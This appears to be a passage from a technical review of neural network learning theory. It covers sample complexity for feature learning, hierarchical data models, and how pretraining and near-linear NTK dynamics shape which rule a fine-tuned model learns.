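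Gradient descent may also fail to follow the Bayesian switch. Chen and colleagues studied a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden values and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five of the inputs as a pentagon and leaves out the sixth, while another arranges all six as a hexagon. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048 compared with 0.069) but a higher λ (8.5 compared with 7). The formula predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in their experiments it happened between 600 and 700. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon during training.

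The learning curves that Marty and colleagues used include the effects of the optimizer, whereas λ depends only on the shape of the loss. Even for a Bayesian learner, the region with the lowest free energy does not always have the lowest test error, as *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) points out.

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. Urdshals and colleagues found that, among Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with a higher estimated λ were generally harder to compress. This suggests that the estimates capture something about complexity.

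### How much data does it take to find a feature?

Both formulas compare rules built from features the learner already has, but a network must also learn those features. Theorists often study this process using multi-index models, in which the label depends on only r directions in the d-dimensional input space. For example, the label might depend on two weighted sums of 1,000 pixel values, so that r = 2 and d = 1,000.

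A lazy network, with its fixed features, needs about d^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k, however few directions matter. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a two-layer network that learns features needs only about

d²r + d·r^k.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, reduced this to about d, which is close to the fewest that any method could need. With 1,000 inputs, two relevant directions and a polynomial of degree 4, and ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, the requirements are:

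| Learner | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Lazy network | 1 trillion |
| Feature learning, Damian and colleagues | 2 million |
| Feature learning, Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 |

In the proof by Damian and colleagues, one large gradient step turns the hidden weights toward the r relevant directions, so the output weights only have to fit a function of r values. The proof requires the target function to curve, on average, along every relevant direction. Without that condition, they argue, learning some polynomials would require about d^(k/2) examples even if only one direction mattered.

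Zhang and colleagues train the hidden weights for more steps, and each step amplifies the strongest directions. If training stops too early, the weights are still too noisy, but if it stops too late, all the units align with the strongest directions and lose the weaker ones. Training length can therefore affect which features the network keeps. Their proof assumes that layers are trained one at a time, and it does not cover targets in which some directions become learnable only after others.

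*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) calculates a sharp threshold for the number of training examples per input dimension, N/d. A two-layer network finds "easy" directions within a few training steps at any fixed ratio, but finds "hard" ones only above the threshold. For instance, if swapping two input coordinates never changes the label, their sum is usually an easy direction and their difference a hard one.

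In the simplest test, the label was the square of one weighted sum of the input variables, which makes that sum a hard direction to learn. A network with a single GELU unit needed about 6 examples per input variable, while the best efficient method needs 0.5. With 1,000 input variables, that is 6,000 examples compared with 500. A network can therefore miss a useful feature even when the data contain enough information to find it.

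Training time also matters. With 17.5 examples per input, the training loss fell while the test loss hardly changed, and the network found the right direction only later. This delay, known as grokking, gets longer as N/d approaches the threshold from above. Montanari and Wang proved that the shape of the loss changes at the threshold. They hypothesize that gradient descent then finds the feature, and their simulations support this.

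### How unlikely is the right network?

*Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) estimates how many examples deeper networks need, based on the probability that random weights already give a function close to the target. If that probability is e^(−E), a Bayesian network needs at least on the order of E examples, because each example can shift the odds by only a limited amount.

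They then look for the least unlikely way for a network to compute the target. Suppose the network has two hidden layers, with n₁ and n₂ units, and the target is a cubic polynomial along one of d input directions. If both layers are lazy, E is about d³. Alternatively, M units in the second layer can specialize by representing the relevant direction. Each specialized unit is unlikely to arise by chance, but having more of them makes it easier for the output weights to produce the target:

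E ≈ M·d + n₂/M.

The best choice is M = √(n₂/d), which makes E about 2√(n₂d). With 100 inputs and 400 units in the second layer, this means two specialized units and an E of 400, compared with a million for the lazy network. If the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so does the number of examples needed.

Units in the first layer can specialize on the direction instead, while the second layer represents the cubic polynomial. E is then about (n₁n₂d)^(1/3), which rises with n₁, so a wide enough first layer makes the second layer more likely to specialize on the direction. Rubin and colleagues saw this change in experiments that widened the first layer while keeping the amount of data fixed. Width can therefore affect which layer represents a feature as well as whether the network learns it.

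For an attention layer, the same method predicts that the number of examples needed with specialization grows as the square root of the length of the input sequence. A sequence four times as long therefore needs twice as many examples with specialization, compared with four times as many without it. Experiments agreed with the square-root prediction, but the method relies on rough scaling arguments and describes only networks that have trained for a long time with noise and weight decay.

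### Deeper variables need more examples

Abstract features in images and language usually build on simpler ones. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, which is artificial data with this structure. Each class can produce any of m equivalent groups of high-level features. Each of those features can produce any of m equivalent groups of simpler features, and so on for ℓ levels. This is like a square made of corners, each of which can be drawn in m ways. A network that treats all m versions of a feature alike has learned a more abstract feature.

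Deep networks needed about

N ≈ c · m^ℓ

examples, where c is the number of classes. Suppose there are 10 classes, 10 equivalent versions and three levels, and each feature produces a pair of simpler ones. A deep network then needs about 10,000 of the 100 million possible inputs. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all the possible inputs. Deep networks trained in the lazy regime also needed a number that grew exponentially with the length of the input, so depth helped only together with feature learning.

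A network could find the hidden features through correlations. Equivalent groups have the same correlation with the label, so a network can learn to treat them alike once it has enough examples to distinguish that correlation from chance. In the experiments, hidden layers stopped responding to swaps between equivalent groups, at every level, at about the same training set size at which the network learned the task.

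When the network has to predict the next token instead of a class, the levels appear one at a time. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, show that tokens connected only through a deeper hidden variable have weaker correlations, which take more data to detect. If each variable produces a pair and the vocabulary has v symbols, level ℓ requires

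N ≈ v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v).

Each additional level therefore needs m² times as much data. With v = 32 and m = 8, the three levels need about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. Transformers trained on such data improved in steps at roughly these training set sizes.

Cagnetta and Wyart also found that more data made a convolutional network of fixed size represent its inputs more abstractly. To measure this, they changed the visible tokens while keeping the hidden variable behind them the same. With little data, the network's hidden layers responded to this change about as strongly as to a change in the hidden variable. Once the training set reached the predicted size, the deeper layers hardly responded to it.

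The evidence from real text is less direct, because the researchers did not look for hidden variables in models trained on it. In Shakespeare's plays, the correlation between two characters of text fell roughly as the distance between them to the power −1.4. The theory then predicts that the length of context a model can use grows as N^(1/2.8), where N is the amount of training data, so 100 times as much data would give about five times as much usable context. Loss curves for Shakespeare and Wikipedia fitted this kind of prediction.

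The theory also assumes a learning procedure based on correlations and does not prove that gradient descent follows it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends the approach and confirms its predictions in several architectures, but does not prove this either. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) describes the original claim of a gap between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

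More data may not help a network learn the right structure if a simpler explanation fits the data equally well. Cagnetta and Wyart cite earlier studies that trained recurrent networks and transformers on text consistent with both a hierarchical grammar and a non-hierarchical one. Neither type of network consistently learned the hierarchical grammar.

The training task can also change how much data is needed. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) argues that networks learn deep variables from much less data when they predict their own internal features instead of tokens. According to the paper, the two methods should reach the same representations when the training set is very large.

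### Growing data and width together

If only the amount of data grows, differences in loss eventually outweigh any fixed preference for simplicity. If only the width grows, the network may fit every training example, and then the feature it uses depends only on its preferences among perfect fits. If both grow, the outcome can depend on which grows faster.

Rubin and colleagues estimate that, for a network to keep learning the feature as its second layer widens, the amount of data has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the width. For the cubic target with 100 inputs, a network with 400 units in that layer needs a few hundred examples, so it can learn the feature from 10,000. With 100 million units, it needs about 100,000 examples, so 10,000 are too few. Above 10 billion units, the lazy solution needs less data than learning the feature does. This estimate uses the standard scaling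 of the weights. If the output weights instead shrink as 1/n, where n is the width, the lower bound may no longer be informative.

The threshold that Montanari and Wang found appears only because they increase the number of examples, N, and the number of inputs, d, together. Increasing only one of them would eventually push N/d above or below any threshold. They let the width go to infinity only afterwards, so their result doesn't cover networks whose width grows along with the data.

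The free energy formula assumes a fixed network, so it may not hold when width and data grow together. Suppose it does hold, and the robust rule's λ exceeds the shortcut's by an amount equal to the width. With 1,000 examples and a width of 10, choosing the robust rule over the shortcut would reduce the loss by 150 bits and add about 100 bits of complexity. With a million examples and the same width, it would reduce the loss by 150,000 bits and add about 200 bits of complexity. But if the width also grew a thousandfold, the added complexity would be about 200,000 bits, which is more than the reduction in loss, so the learner would go back to the shortcut.

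Larger networks could also have the opposite effect, by reducing the penalty on complicated rules. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider transformers had a weaker penalty on complexity. In the bird example, halving every fixed penalty has the same effect on the choice of rule as doubling the data. It moves the window in which the learner uses the robust rule from 3,000–90,000 examples to 1,500–45,000. A learner with 60,000 photographs would therefore use the environment-specific rule instead of the robust one if its penalties were halved.

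According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), rigorous theories of how performance improves with scale have only recently begun to include feature learning, and only in shallow networks. They also barely cover training repeatedly on the same data, which is becoming more common as developers run short of new text.

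## What changes when the network is already pretrained?

Pretraining can reverse a network's preference between two rules, because the features it has already learned make some rules easier to learn. Most of the theory so far assumes that training starts from random weights, but language models are often trained on ambiguous data only during fine-tuning, when engineers continue training a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. If that dataset contains only red squares and blue circles, a network that already represents shape strongly may classify them by shape, even though it would have used colour if it had started from random weights.

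### Each feature gets its own starting size

Anguita and colleagues worked out this head start exactly for the diagonal linear network. In their version, each coefficient comes from hidden weights w and output weights v, in a positive and a negative pathway:

βᵢ = wᵢ⁺vᵢ⁺ − wᵢ⁻vᵢ⁻.

They train the network on a pretraining task to zero training error. They then give both pathways the same hidden weight, the sum of the two pretrained ones, and set every output weight to a constant γ. The output therefore starts again from zero, and pretraining affects fine-tuning only through the size of the hidden weights.

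For the shape-and-colour example, their result means that the fine-tuned coefficients follow

βᵢ = gᵢ sinh(νxᵢ), with gᵢ = m(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (bᵢ/m)²)) + γ².

As before, xᵢ is the strength of input i, and ν grows until the network fits the data. The coefficient that pretraining gave to input i is bᵢ, and m is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number r, which runs from −1 to 1, compares the layers before pretraining and is negative if the output weights started larger than the hidden ones. Pretraining gives each input its own g, whereas g was the same for every input when the initial weights were random and of a single size.

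Suppose colour again enters at strength 2 and shape at strength 1, the target output is 2, and m is 0.001. Pretraining has given shape a coefficient of 1 and colour a coefficient of 0. With r and γ both at 0, g is about 1 for shape and 0.002 for colour, so shape supplies 98% of the output and the network classifies a red circle as a circle. Without pretraining, g would be 0.002 for both inputs, and shape would supply only 2%.

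The same pretrained coefficients can lead to very different results:

| Relative size r | Output weight γ | Shape's share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98% |
| −0.9 | 0 | 88% |
| −0.99 | 0 | 54% |
| −0.999 | 0 | 22% |
| 0 | 10 | 20% |

The pretrained networks in the first four rows compute exactly the same function, but they differ in how much their hidden weights contribute to it. If the output weights started much larger, pretraining left the hidden weights small. Fine-tuning then starts from weights so small that the sparse preference for the strongest input dominates again. In the last row, the new output weights are so large that the differences from pretraining have little effect, and the network ends close to the lazy solution for random weights.

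Solving the equations for this example shows how large the head start has to be. Shape supplies more than half of the output only if

g for shape > 4 cosh(ν) × g for colour.

In the lazy limit, ν is close to 0 and cosh(ν) is close to 1, so shape's starting size must be four times colour's. When all the starting sizes are small, ν has to grow further, and the required ratio can rise into the hundreds or thousands.

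### Reusing old features or building new ones

Anguita and colleagues describe the bias of fine-tuning as a penalty on each coefficient βᵢ. The penalty grows as |βᵢ| to a power between 1, which favours using few inputs, and 2, which favours using many. It also depends on the strength of the pretrained feature, |bᵢ|, raised to a power between −1 and 0. At −1, the penalty is much smaller for strong pretrained features, and at 0, pretraining makes no difference.

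They prove that these two powers always add up to at least 1. Full dependence on pretraining (−1) therefore requires a power of 2 on the new coefficient, so the network can't also have the strongest preference for a few inputs. A compromise between the two is possible, which gives four regimes:

| Regime | Penalty on a coefficient | Settings that lead to it | Fine-tuning task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
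| Rich, independent of pretraining | \|β\| | r near −1, γ near 0 | A few features that pretraining didn't use |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | β²/\|b\| | m near 0, r near 1 | The same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | β² | Very large m or γ | None of the three tasks compared |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | In between | Intermediate r | A small subset of the pretrained features |

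They also used a method from statistical physics to calculate the test error for tasks with many inputs, and simulations agreed with the results. Pretraining used 10% of the inputs. When fine-tuning used the same 10%, making r more negative increased the error, because the network reused less of what it had learned. When fine-tuning used a tenth of those inputs, a more negative r reduced the error, because the network had to select among old features.

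The effect of r also depends on the amount of pretraining data. With very little data, r hardly affected the error, because the network had learned little worth reusing. With somewhat more data, but still fewer examples than inputs, a negative r could help even when the two tasks used the same inputs, because it let the network correct features it had learned imperfectly.

This model has no separate width to vary. It also resets the output weights, which engineers don't do when they fine-tune a language model to keep predicting words.

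### Do deeper networks behave this way?

To test the theory, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. They multiplied the initial weights of every part except the last group of blocks and the classifier by a constant κ. A κ below 1 is analogous to a negative r.

A small κ improved test accuracy after fine-tuning, although the ranking of κ values was not always consistent. Larger initial weights throughout the network made accuracy worse. Shrinking the final classifier before fine-tuning helped at intermediate amounts of data. These changes also gave the last layer's representations fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those dimensions were inherited from pretraining, as the theory predicts for the rich regime that depends on pretraining.

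A small κ still helped when they fine-tuned on images of house numbers, when they pretrained on 60 classes and fine-tuned on 40, and, though slightly less, when they used Adam. They also pretrained a one-layer transformer for a million steps on addition and multiplication modulo 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned it for 32,000 steps on nine moduli. Smaller initial embedding weights generally reduced the error, and moduli that shared no prime factors with the pretraining moduli were noticeably harder.

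These experiments measured accuracy, not which of two cues the network used, and they didn't control how many features the tasks shared. The ResNets also used batch normalization, which cancels much of the direct effect of rescaling the weights, so some of the benefit may have come from a change in the effective learning rate.

### Is fine-tuning a language model close to linear?

If fine-tuning changes a language model's features very little, the NTK of the pretrained model largely determines which rule the model learns. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, using 14 classification tasks rewritten as fill-in-the-blank questions. For example, the model judged a review by choosing "great" or "terrible" as the missing word.

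Their theory explains why such a prompt could make fine-tuning nearly linear. If a wide enough pretrained model can already fill in the blank correctly, its remaining error shrinks as width grows, and so does the change needed to remove it. They prove that fine-tuning on tasks like this becomes linear in the infinite-width limit.

The pretrained kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, but not all. These are average test accuracies with 64 examples per label, using SGD:

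| Task | Fine-tuning | Fixed pretrained kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues also checked whether a first-order approximation reproduced the fine-tuned model and whether the kernel stayed similar, because good accuracy alone doesn't show that training is linear. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed, but the thresholds were lenient, since the approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

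They blame poor prompts for several of the failures. The TREC prompt, for example, was only a colon. Without prompts, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 with them. The learning rate also seemed to matter. The kernel did well on a news classification task, but the best fine-tuning run with Adam used a larger learning rate and was not close to linear.

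Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make a weaker assumption. They follow how learning from one example changes the model's predictions on others, one step at a time. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it, a training step on example x with label y changes the log probabilities on another input x′ by about

−η · A(x′) · K_t(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate, K_t is the NTK at step t, G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw outputs, and A converts changes in raw outputs into changes in log probability. The kernel can change at every step, so this formula also applies to a model that is learning new features. The formula is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning is linear.

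According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland checked that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This may be enough to preserve the inductive bias. In the earlier toy kernel, a step on a red square changed the output for a red circle 3/5 as much as the output for the red square itself. If both effects doubled, the network would learn faster but reach the same solution.

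Newer measurements on larger models support the same conclusion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel stayed above 0.99. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing features. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order approximation errors below 0.001 for CodeLlama-34B on two tasks. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found that the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model drifted by less than 0.011 on average in every group of parameters.

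### Why near-linearity may be overstated

Small weight changes don't guarantee that fine-tuning is linear, as the upstream networks of Kunin and colleagues showed. Some tests of the linear approximation also covered only very small weight changes. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025), for example, tested it where the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25%.

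Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning is not automatically linear but that engineers can keep it nearly so by penalizing the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They prove a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, from one point in training, show that moving less doesn't always mean behaving more linearly:

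| Penalty strength | Distance moved | Gap from linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 0.5 reduced the distance by more than two-thirds, but the gap grew. Only the strongest penalty reduced the gap substantially, and it also lowered accuracy.

A kernel can also change in a way that matters while its cosine similarity to the original stays at 0.99. Kowsher and Chen divided the sum of a kernel's eigenvalues by the largest one, which gives a rough count of the patterns that carry most of the signal. They got values between 1.5 and 5.2 in three language models. Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and five others, including colour and shape, have eigenvalues of 1. If fine-tuning doubled the eigenvalue for shape, the cosine similarity between the old and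 new kernels would still be 0.995. But the kernel, which initially had no preference between shape and colour, would now favour shape by 2 to 1.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) proves that very wide pretrained transformers fine-tune almost linearly, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. But the proof assumes that pretraining barely moved the weights from their random starting values. A model pretrained that way would be lazy, so it could not have learned a new shape feature for fine-tuning to use. Malladi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that pretraining has already almost solved the task.

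The output layer also affects how much the features change. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that training this layer first leaves less error to correct, so the features change less during fine-tuning. It also finds that the size of the output weights affects this change, which fits the role of γ in the theory of Anguita and colleagues.

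The evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear is fairly good when the dataset is small, the prompt suits the task and the updates are small. It is much weaker for long fine-tuning runs with large learning rates, or for tasks unlike anything in pretraining.

### How size could act through pretraining

When fine-tuning is nearly linear, pretraining can favour shape in two ways. One is to build a stronger shape feature. The earlier toy kernel had eigenvalues of 4 for colour and 1 for shape, so it labelled a red circle by colour. If pretraining raised the shape eigenvalue to 9, the output for a red circle would be (4 − 9)/13, or about −0.38, and the model would classify it as a circle.

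The other is through the answers the model already gives. A language model usually starts fine-tuning with its own predictions f₀, and the kernel only has to correct the errors that remain:

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀),

where the last f₀ lists the initial predictions on the training examples. Suppose the model starts halfway to the shape rule, with an output of 0.5 for squares and −0.5 for circles, and keeps the original kernel, which favours colour by 4 to 1. Fine-tuning adds 0.4 for colour and 0.1 for shape, so colour ends with a weight of 0.4 and shape with 0.6. The output for a red circle is −0.2, and the model still follows shape. If it had started with the full shape rule, there would be no error to correct, and fine-tuning would change nothing.

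A larger model could therefore prefer shape after fine-tuning because pretraining gave it a stronger shape feature or better initial answers, even if size had no effect on fine-tuning itself. The theory from Malladi and colleagues suggests that wider models may also depend more on what they learned in pretraining, because they need to change less during fine-tuning. But pretraining could equally strengthen the colour feature, and a larger model would then keep using the colour rule.

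Researchers could separate these effects by taking pretrained models of several sizes and using each one's initial predictions and kernel to forecast its answer for a red circle after fine-tuning. If the forecasts were correct, any difference between sizes would have come from pretraining. If they failed mainly for the larger models, size would also be changing how the models learn during fine-tuning.
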